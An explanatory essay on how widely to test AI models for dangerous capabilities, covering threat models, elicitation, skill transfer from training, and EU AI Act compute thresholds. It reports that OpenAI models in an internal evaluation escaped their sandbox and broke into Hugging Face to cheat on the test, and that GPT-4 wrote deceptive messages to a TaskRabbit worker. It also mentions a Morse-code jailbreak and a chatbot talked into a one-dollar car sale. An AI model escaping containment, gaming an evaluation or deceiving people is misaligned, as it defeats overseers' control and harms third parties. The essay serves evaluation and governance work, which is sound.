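# How Widely to Test AI Systems for Dangerous Capabilities

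## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure and what their scope includes

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether, and how well, an AI system can do something that would materially help cause severe harm. Developers of large AI models test how well their models can attack computer networks, help make biological or chemical weapons, manipulate people, and do AI research without supervision. The results affect whether a developer releases a model, to whom, and with what protections.

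The scope of an evaluation is what it covers: the models, the kinds of harm, the tasks, the set-up, the people who might misuse the system, and the moment of testing. Scope is hard to settle because many AI products are built on general-purpose models, which can competently do many distinct tasks and which developers can adapt to do more. Suppose a shop uses such a model to build a customer-service assistant for its website that tracks parcels and arranges refunds. The model can probably also write software and answer questions about microbiology. Whether anyone should test the assistant for hacking skill depends on which of the model's abilities the evaluator counts as part of the assistant.

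### When a skill becomes dangerous

Carter Musheno's 2026 primer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, counts a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, so many impressive skills are harmless. The primer compares what an actor already has (money, expertise, materials and staff) to a ladder, and the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor to a gate. AI can add rungs to the ladder. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds little for a person without centrifuges, but may add a good deal for a state that already runs a civilian nuclear industry. Whether a capability is dangerous therefore depends on the actor and the outcome, and an evaluator must specify both to decide what to measure.

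*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) concerns harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or similarly severe disruption of the political order. It lists nine capabilities that could contribute to such harms: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (breaking out of its environment, earning money and running copies of itself). It leaves out web browsing and the understanding of text, though both would help with almost everything on the list. It also notes that a model could contribute to such harms without having all nine capabilities, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system can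 supply a skill it lacks.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the relevant task if it "tried". The paper separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. Much of the trouble in this field arises because tests record performance, while evaluators want to know about competence.

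Propensity is what a system tends to do, and it can differ widely from capability. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of what models tend to do when they act as agents, general capability was largely unrelated to safety propensity. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had low rates of unsafe behaviour in standard tests (2.2% and 7.8%), but under pressure, rates in the group of models that included them rose as high as 59.3%. A capability score would not have predicted that rise. Propensity can also distort a capability score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which may do badly on persuasion tasks because it lacks the inclination rather than the skill.

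Safeguards are tested separately from capabilities. They include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who gets access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses capability evaluations to determine whether safeguards are necessary, and red teaming, in which testers attack the protected system, to determine whether the safeguards are sufficient.

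The model underlying the shop's assistant may be able to write a working exploit for a flaw in a web server, but may almost never do so unprompted. The shop's filter may also block most requests for one. If an evaluator types a request for ransomware into the chat window and is refused, they have learnt something about the safeguards but almost nothing about the model's capability.

The properties can still combine in one event. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The break-in required the kind of skill the evaluation was meant to measure, a tendency to use that skill against a target nobody had assigned, and containment too weak to stop it.

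### How a test runs

A test starts from a threat model, an account of who could cause a harm, by which steps, and where AI would help. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives the example of a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. Experts believe most novices fail because they lack hands-on laboratory skill, so the test measures whether a model removes that bottleneck.

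Evaluators cannot ethically ask novices to grow a pathogen, so they design a proxy task, which is a safe task that requires the same skills. The proxy could be a harmless laboratory procedure or a set of questions about why an experiment failed.

The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance, for instance by using better prompts, extra tools or a version of the model that seldom refuses. The Frontier Model Forum report bases the amount of effort on what the relevant adversaries could realistically do themselves.

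The evaluator scores the result, usually against a human baseline. If novices using the model still perform far below trained virologists on the key steps, that is evidence that the bottleneck remains.

Last, the evaluator compares the score with a capability threshold, the level at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards. A threshold stated in words, such as "can help people with basic technical training to create and deploy a weapon", first has to be turned into a number. Shah and colleagues describe that mapping and the argument it permits, which is that a model scoring below the number lacks the capability, so misuse is implausible and no mitigation is needed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice on how developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act, adds a safety margin, partly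 because testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do.

Each link in this chain is an assumption. Experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck. A model that fails at inventing new biological threats (the Frontier Model Forum's example) may still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. Testers may also have missed a way to elicit the capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that was found, only after its release, to consistently give bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code. The paper concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A high score on a good proxy is therefore stronger evidence than a low one.

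Evaluators use four main formats:

- Multiple-choice tests, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, check quickly and cheaply whether a model has knowledge that an attacker would want.
- Free-text questions ask the model to produce an answer of its own, for instance a diagnosis of a failed virology experiment, which the evaluator grades against expert answers.
- Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal to reach over many steps, as in "capture the flag" exercises, where it must break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.
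- Trials with human participants measure uplift, that is, how much better people do with the model than with the tools they already had.

Evaluations of the same hazard can produce different results depending on the task. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. A trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that access to a model had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage procedure. Both results can be right because writing a protocol and carrying one out are different skills. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about models from late 2026.

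### From rules about uses to tests of models

Many early plans for governing AI sorted systems by where people would use them. The draft EU AI Act listed "high-risk" applications, and the obligations for a system depended on whether its application was on the list. Shevlane and colleagues, 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and research institutes, thought this approach was incomplete. General-purpose models had shown harmful capabilities that their developers never intended, and a model with such capabilities could be a risk even in a seemingly low-risk setting. Their paper covered tools for assessing models, but they also wanted tools for assessing settings and did not propose dropping the rules about uses.

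ARC Evals, then a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. During that testing, the team used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on the job site TaskRabbit. OpenAI and its outside testers had also examined GPT-4's skill in cyber operations and whether it could buy certain chemicals.

As of late 2026, the large developers test in-house and often publish the results in the "system cards" that accompany new models. Shanghai AI Lab published a similar assessment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* puts the number of evaluation organisations worldwide at a few dozen. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge to monitor their systems'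 capabilities and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

### Three ranges that can set the scope

An evaluator can base the scope of testing on the task the system was trained for, the use the developer offers it for, or everything people can get it to do.

If the shop's contractor specialised the model on old conversations between customers and staff, testing the trained task means checking whether the assistant finds the right parcel and quotes the refund policy correctly. This is ordinary quality testing and worth doing, but it would test any of the nine capabilities on the 2023 list only by accident, so the evaluator would learn almost nothing about dangerous capabilities.

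Testing for the intended use includes the setting, in which the assistant talks to real customers, some of them dishonest, and has access to an order database and a refund tool. The evaluator therefore tests whether a customer can talk it into a refund they aren't owed or get another customer's address from it. These harms are real but mostly small. The scope also depends on whose intended use counts. The shop uses the model for customer service, but the company that made it also offers it for programming, research and much else, so the company's intended use is very wide and excludes mainly what its terms of service forbid.

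The reachable range covers every task, including forbidden ones, that people can get the system to do with realistic effort, tools and further training. To test this range, the evaluator removes the shop's instructions, gives the model a command line and software for working in many steps, and checks whether it can find and exploit flaws in a network or correct a failed virology procedure.

Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot* describes a 2023 incident at a car dealership in Watsonville, California. A visitor named Chris White noticed that the dealer's chat assistant ran on ChatGPT and asked it for Python code, which it wrote. Another visitor got it to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for one dollar. Agreeing to that sale was a failure within the assistant's intended use, and a test of sales conversations could have caught it. Writing Python was entirely outside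 the intended use. Harmless code is not evidence of a dangerous capability, but the incident shows that a general-purpose model deployed as a car dealer's assistant could still do things unrelated to selling cars.

What counts as "realistic" depends on a person's access to the model. A visitor to the shop's website has only the chat window. The shop's programmers can give the model new instructions and tools. Anyone who holds a copy of the model's parameters can train it further. The reachable range grows with each kind of access, so an evaluator has to say whose access is being considered. The narrower ranges take less effort to test and are closer to what ordinary users will meet, but a determined misuser works in the reachable range. The European Commission's chapter requires testers to match both the elicitation skills of the relevant misusers and the expected context of use, including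 its tools. The chapter places that duty on the maker of the underlying model and none on the shop.

### The choices that make up scope

Picking a range does not finish the job. An evaluator has six things to settle, and can set each of them narrowly or broadly.

| Choice | Narrow setting for the shop's assistant | Broad setting |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The specialised assistant | The assistant, the model beneath it, and that model before safety training |
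| Hazard domains | None that reaches severe harm; fraud and data leaks at most | Cyberattack, weapons, manipulation, loss of human control |
| Tasks | Refund disputes, attempts to extract an address | Finding software flaws, correcting failed laboratory work |
| Configuration | The shop's instructions, filters and refund tool in place | Filters off, few refusals, extra tools, long running time |
| Actors | Ordinary and dishonest customers | Novices, experts, well-funded groups, the system acting alone |
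| Time | Once, before launch | During training, before release, and after it |

The choices of hazards, configuration and actor affect one another. A broad list of hazards does little good if the evaluator tests only a configuration that refuses every question. For that reason, Shevlane and colleagues wanted models tested both with and without their added tools and filters, and warned that tests run after safety training, at the end of development, may reveal little about the underlying model. Which configuration to test also depends on the actor, because a well-resourced group may be able to remove a model's safety training, while a novice may have to rely on tricks circulating online.

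The timing of an evaluation matters because the capabilities people can draw out of a model can change even when the model does not. GPT-3 had existed for many months when researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step could markedly improve its performance. An evaluation before that discovery would have understated what the model could do, even if its tasks were well chosen. The European Commission's chapter therefore calls for light tests at set points throughout a model's life and a full assessment before it goes on the market.

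A full assessment also takes time, and a shortage of time can narrow its scope even if no one has argued for narrowing it. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, and AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, has a similar figure. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release in September 2026. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end received four days.

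## Whether the trained task or the full range of tasks should set the scope

A tester with four days for a model, as SecureBio had for Astra, needs a reason for every task on the list and for every task left off it. The usual argument for testing the reachable range, meaning everything people can get a system to do, has three premises:

1. The harm a system can contribute to depends on what people can make it do.
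2. The people who misuse a system choose its tasks, and the developer does not.
3. Training a system for one task also makes it better at others.

If all three hold, testing only the trained task or the intended use will miss some capabilities that matter, so the evaluator should test the full range of tasks the system can reach.

The conclusion depends most on the third premise. If a system could do only what its developer trained it to do, a broad test would find nothing that a test of the trained task missed.

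The first premise is true in the sense that a system's capabilities limit the harm it can contribute to. A system cannot supply a working exploit unless it can write one. Even then, it may do little damage, because few people have access to it or because the likely targets have already fixed the flaw. A capability test estimates the most a system could contribute, and the setting determines how much of that becomes harm. Critics of broad scope base their argument on this difference between potential and actual harm.

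Direct evidence supports the second premise. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude, a general-purpose model, to build a large data-extortion scheme that would previously have taken a whole team. Anthropic did not offer Claude for that purpose. If anything, the premise is too narrow, because it assumes a human misuser, and no person had chosen the target when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

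### Systems with tightly limited inputs and outputs

A chess engine takes in a position and gives back a move. Nobody can ask it for ransomware, and it has no way to return code. Its training gave it no skill at anything except chess, so an evaluator who tested it for cyberattack would be wasting the day. The third premise fails for such a system, and the trained task is the right scope. (A narrow system can still be dangerous at its own task, as some specialised biological models may be, but then a test of the trained task is the one that would find the danger.)

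*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an essay on a personal blog, extends the point to systems that have an intelligent model inside them. Its example is an image classifier that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however intelligent the model inside it is. The essay is right about anyone who can reach the model only through the classifier. But an engineer who replaces the surrounding system with a command line, or a thief who copies the model's parameters, gets whatever the model can do, which for a chess engine is only to play chess. So an evaluator who justifies a narrow scope by pointing to limited outputs has to check what the underlying model can do and who could get past the limits.

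The shop's customer-service assistant does badly on both checks. It accepts any text and can return any text, and the model underneath is general-purpose.

### Training task by task, and generalising to new tasks

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo drew a distinction that explains why the chess engine and the assistant need different tests. In the task-based approach, developers train a system on each task they want it to perform, and it does well only on tasks it has practised a great deal. The reinforcement-learning systems of the time, which learnt by trial and error from rewards, worked this way, so StarCraft, Dota and Go each needed a separate system. In the generalisation-based approach, a system does well at new tasks with little or no training on them because it can draw on what it learnt from other tasks. Ngo's example was GPT-2, which OpenAI trained only to predict the next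 word of a text, and which then achieved the best results to date on many other language tasks.

Eric Drexler argued that task-by-task training would scale up to superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks. Ngo was sceptical. A system can't get thousands of practice runs at some work, such as running a company, so it would have to generalise to do that work well.

If a system is trained task by task, the list of training tasks is close to a full inventory of what it can do, so an evaluator can pick out the dangerous tasks and test those. A system that generalises can also do tasks it wasn't trained on. Systems generalise to different degrees. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) grades generalisation as local (coping with small variations on a known task), broad (flexibility across related tasks) and extreme, which the paper equates with general intelligence.

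Developers of current language models combine the two approaches. They first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, the stage Ngo had in mind with GPT-2. They then post-train it on chosen tasks, often coding and mathematics, because a program can check the answers. The third premise therefore raises the empirical question of how far gains from post-training spread beyond the tasks chosen for it.

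### Where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected companies and software maintainers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of the model. In one test, it had to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for flaws that the previous model, Opus 4.6, had found in part of the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, whereas Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

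In another test, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each could cause, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a program remotely overnight, and had a complete exploit in the morning.

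Carlini and colleagues wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and added that the improvements that help a model patch flaws also help it exploit them.

This supports the third premise, with some reservations. The account of the training comes from the developer, and outsiders can't check it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests and confirmed that Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models and could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to. Those tests didn't show where the model's skill came from.

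Anthropic had also trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to find and patch security flaws. Its 2025 post described the cyber skills of previous Claude models as by-products of building generally useful assistants, but said the company had assigned researchers to improve these defensive skills in Sonnet 4.5. The researchers deliberately avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If Anthropic carried that defensive training over into Mythos Preview, the model's exploit-writing came partly from training closely related to hacking, not only from ordinary programming.

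Either way, a test limited to the trained skills would have missed the change. In March 2026 Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, with a success rate near 0% at developing exploits unaided. An evaluator who concluded from this that the next model didn't need to be tested for exploitation would have been wrong within a month.

### How far training in one field carries into another

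Writing exploits is similar to programming, so Mythos Preview shows transfer between closely related skills. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested transfer between less similar fields by training a model in one field and measuring its performance in others. None were designed to measure a dangerous capability, and most used models much smaller than the leading ones, but they show what kind of skill transfers.

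The training method makes a large difference to whether gains spread beyond the trained task. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most of the models that got better at mathematics had not improved in other areas. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and earns a reward for correct ones. The scores below are percentages on tests outside mathematics.

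| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising invented statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 11 points without lowering the other scores. Imitation training improved some skills and badly damaged others. The planning score rose about sixfold under both methods, perhaps partly because the raw model learned to answer in the expected format.

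Huan and colleagues also summarise transfer in a single index, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies by 100. The raw scores are a safer guide. A second imitation-trained model gained little at mathematics, yet its index for other kinds of reasoning was 741.5, against 79.6 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the difference comes from its small gain in mathematics and that one planning test.

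The effect of training also depends on the field being tested. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning in any of four fields raised a small model's score on a mathematics test by about 20 points, while logic and puzzle scores improved mainly when the training data came from those fields. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly found that mathematics, code and science gained from training in other fields, while logic, simulation and work with tables gained little. The paper's explanation is that pre-training had already given the model deep knowledge of the first three fields, which reinforcement learning brought out even when the exercises came from another field. Scores rose less on harder mathematics and code tests than on easy ones.

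Not every result fits this pattern. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that models trained on games improved at algebra by 21.8% while remaining poor at the games. The studies disagree on whether mathematics training helps programming. Huan and colleagues found that it did, as did *Breaking Barriers* (2025), which reports an average gain of 4.77%, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that it often made programming worse. An evaluator therefore can't rely on published studies alone to tell which skills a given course of training will improve.

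*Breaking Barriers* also found that training models on mathematics, code or both did not improve their performance on knowledge-intensive tasks, where the average change was -0.27%. Practice at algebra, for example, does not teach a model the facts those tasks require.

A way of working does seem to carry over to other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trained a model to use code while solving mathematics problems, and the model also improved in physics, biology, business and philosophy. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 long office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and calendars, none of which included software engineering. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic programming work, rose by 5.8 percentage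 points, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test of its own work nearly doubled. They believe the long tasks taught it to keep track of goals and check results, but they call this a hypothesis. Their employer, Surge AI, sells training data, so it has an interest in the finding.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reaches a similar view within programming. After reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-built tasks, the median number of steps the model Kimi K2.7 Code needed on one outside benchmark fell from 150 to 98. The paper attributes the transfer to the model learning "a way of finishing work", since it already had most of the knowledge.

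These results support a narrower third premise, that post-training on one kind of task improves how a model carries out tasks in any area where it learned the relevant knowledge in pre-training. For example, coding practice won't teach a model virology, but it may help a model that has already read a lot of virology complete long tasks in that field. If so, the scope of a test should depend more on what the model read in pre-training than on what its developer trained it for afterwards.

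### The dispute over emergent abilities

Anthropic's 2025 post called its models' unplanned cyber skills "emergent", a word with a contested history. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues used it for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition was near zero in smaller versions and rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

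Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from the scoring. If an answer has ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score for whole answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden jump on a test that gives no partial credit. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two measures, which were all-or-nothing or similarly abrupt.

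In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their pre-training loss, which is how badly they predict text. Even under smooth measures, performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved.

For evaluators of dangerous capabilities, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. One of Mythos Preview's browser exploits chained four flaws, and an attacker who manages only three of them gets nothing. Finer measures can warn that a jump in the all-or-nothing score is near, but the jump still matters to the victim. The third premise doesn't depend on how the dispute is resolved, because it requires only that skills appear without anyone training for them, whether suddenly or gradually.

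### Why no benchmark measures everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticizes broad benchmarks that claim to measure general ability. It compares them to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world but displays arbitrary categories of things. The paper argues that any set of test items is finite and that people choose the items for their own reasons. High scores show skill at those items, but in the paper's view, the claim to measure "language understanding" as a whole lacks construct validity, which is evidence that a test measures what it is named after. The paper recommends that developers present benchmarks as tests of specific, well-defined tasks in a stated context.

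*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) holds that the problem has since got worse, and that adding many narrow benchmarks together does not fix it.

The criticism seriously undermines one use of broad testing, in which a developer runs a model through a long list of hazards and then declares it safe in general. It applies much less to a test for one named capability. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues against benchmarks of general intelligence but accepts benchmarks where the task in the test is the goal, as in reading radiographs. Breaking into a patched program is such a task. The danger was clear without a theory of general ability when Mythos Preview took control of ten patched programs.

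Proxy tasks are more open to doubt about what they measure. Raji and colleagues would ask whether a virology quiz, for example, is a good stand-in for laboratory work. *On the Measure of Intelligence* suggests one way to answer this: measure how well success on the test predicts success on a range of real tasks. That is hard to do when the real task is a crime. A broad evaluation is therefore better built as a set of separate tests, each with its own argument for why it measures what it is meant to measure, than as one score for dangerousness.

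### Safety in the model and safety in its setting

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, dispute the first premise. They argue that, with a few exceptions, whether a model is safe depends on where and how people use it. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary, and might ask the reader to open an attachment because a deadline is near. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model is not given, so a model that refused all help with phishing would have to refuse to write emails. They conclude that defences belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

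They make the same argument about biological weapons, that information about pathogens is already on the internet and the hard steps are getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. At least for models from mid-2025, this view fits the laboratory trial in which access to a model gave novices no significant help.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply posted in May 2024, accepts many of these points but rejects the blanket conclusion. It argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that the best choice depends on the case. Open release is obviously a case for assessing the model, because the developer can't control the setting once anyone can download the parameters. The model's capabilities are then most of what the developer can assess before release.

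Judgements about the setting also go out of date when capabilities change. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor, citing earlier joint work, judged that open models added little risk beyond that of existing tools for automated vulnerability detection. Two years later Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. Human experts had checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Mythos Preview is not an open model, so this doesn't refute the earlier judgement, but anyone who still relies on it needs to repeat the capability tests.

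Narayanan and Kapoor are much less opposed to broad testing than their essay's title suggests. They think it pointless to ask whether a model can be misused, because "the answer is always yes". They want red teams to find out what attackers can newly do with the best models, such as automating a whole cyberattack from searching social media to hiding the traces, so that defenders get early warning. They want outsiders to lead this work, since a developer that builds a powerful attack tool around its own model may learn something it would rather not know. Such a programme would put considerable effort into testing the reachable range. They disagree with many developers about how to use the results, which they think should mostly go towards defences outside the model.

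### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The usual rule in product safety offers a more practical limit on scope. It makes manufacturers responsible for a product's intended use and for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as standing on a chair. The EU's AI Act includes this rule in its requirements for high-risk systems, and defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

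*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares this tradition with the testing of frontier models. In what the paper calls downstream safety, engineers assess a self-driving car for the roads, speed limits and weather in which it will operate. Upstream safety concerns a model that others can train further for many purposes, and covers questions that aren't specific to one application, such as whether the model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

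The rule of testing for intended use and foreseeable misuse works well for the shop. Since the incident at the car dealership in Watsonville, a shop should expect visitors to ask its chatbot for computer code as well as refunds. The rule does little to narrow the scope of testing for the company that made the underlying model, because the model's intended use is already very wide and each new incident adds to the list of foreseeable misuses. That list has included extortion since Anthropic described a case of it. The maker of a general-purpose model would therefore have to test close to the full range of tasks the model can be made to do.

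This rule still leaves gaps. It covers misuse only if someone can foresee it, but the third premise is about skills that developers did not plan. The rule also assumes that danger starts when a product reaches its users. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objected that many such policy proposals fail to address the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. The break-in at Hugging Face is a later example, because it happened during an internal evaluation, with no customer or intended use to test against.

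It therefore makes sense for the shop to test its assistant's intended use, and for the company that made the model to test the full range of tasks within the model's reach, once for all the businesses that build on it. This division no longer works if the shop trains the model further or gives it powerful new tools, because the maker's tests no longer cover what the shop has built.

### Choosing the tasks and deciding when to stop

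Even a company that accepts the case for broad scope can't test everything. For example, 20 skills, 30 subject fields, 10 sets of tools and 5 languages would make 30,000 combinations. In 2025 Anthropic put the cost of giving Sonnet 4.5 thirty attempts at a single cybersecurity task at about $45. At that price, testing one task per combination, with thirty attempts each, would cost $1.35 million, and a single task would have to represent, say, all of organic chemistry done in French with a web browser. Dividing the fields more finely could double the number of combinations. "The full range" can therefore only mean the range from which an evaluator draws tasks, and the evaluator needs rules for how to choose them and when to stop.

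A workable rule is to include a task if its result could change a judgement about some step on a path to severe harm. This would include writing an exploit but not writing Latin verse. The transfer studies also suggest which tasks to retest first. After heavy training in programming, these are cyberattack tasks, because they are closest to the skill that improved, followed by long tasks in any hazardous field that the model already knows well. The selection rule covers only dangers that somebody has thought of, so part of the budget has to go to open-ended exploration.

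One of the two decisions about when to stop testing is how many times to try each task. On CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software flaws, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the flaws under a limit of $2 per flaw, and 66.7% when Anthropic removed the limit and allowed thirty attempts. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that keeps sampling where a result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. *Knowing When to Stop*, which sets out the method, reports that the method removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials in an evaluation of 200 items with ten runs each. The method is more cautious about stopping with weak models, where rare successes matter most. The Firefox test shows the risk of stopping early, because Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and a tester who stopped after fifty would most likely have recorded no successes.

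The other decision is when to stop adding tasks. An evaluator can reasonably stop once no further result would change what the developer does. This may be because the model has already crossed the threshold and the developer will add the safeguards anyway, or because the model, even with strong elicitation, keeps failing at steps that every known path to the harm requires. Often time runs out first, and then the evaluator should publish a list of the untested tasks so that readers don't assume the model lacks those capabilities.

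## Deciding which models need broad testing

Testing everything a model can be made to do is expensive, so someone has to decide which models need it. The newest model from OpenAI or Google clearly does. The decision is harder for a model that only transcribes speech, one that writes DNA sequences, or a customised copy of a model that another company has already tested. Lawmakers decide mainly by how general a model is and how much computation was used to train it. Both criteria help, but an evaluator who relied on them alone would skip some specialised biological models that can be dangerous.

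### How EU law recognises a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act classifies some systems by intended use and others by capability. Whether a system is "high-risk", as software that ranks job applicants is, depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions and sales material. Draft guidance from May 2026, which Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises, makes this classification harder to evade. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, regulators will treat those uses as intended.

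The Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on the model itself, not on how the developer puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start from this definition, under which such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems or applications. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This is an awkward gap, because the models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face were still in an internal evaluation.

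A developer can't easily check whether its model has "significant generality". The Commission thought it infeasible to list the tasks that make a model general, so it chose a figure that developers can calculate. Its indicative criterion has two parts:

- The developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, to train the model.
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

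The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It counts computer code as text.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Trained on 17 trillion tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters would take about 10²³ FLOP, one with 100 billion about 10²⁵, and one with a trillion about 10²⁶. Each of these compute figures appears in a law or its guidance.

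The Commission acknowledges that compute is only a proxy. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, while one below it can still qualify if it can do a wide range. For example, the guidelines exclude models that only transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, play chess or video games, or simulate the weather, even if they were trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. They also exclude a music generator, although it can sing lyrics and so produces language.

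Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a developer whose model passes 10²³ FLOP of training compute mostly has to produce paperwork, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Developers must evaluate a model for severe risks only if it is a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model is in that class if it has "high impact capabilities", which it is presumed to have once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

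A provider can contest the presumption by showing, for instance with benchmark results, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It can't contest the presumption by citing its safeguards, because the Commission holds that a model with strong safeguards still poses the risk and that the provider still has to assess it. Evaluators should also assess the risk before they consider safeguards.

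The standard of comparison is less helpful. "High-impact" means matching or exceeding the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. A model that can help with a cyberattack doesn't lose that ability when a better model comes out, so an evaluator should judge it by the harm it could do rather than by how it compares with other models.

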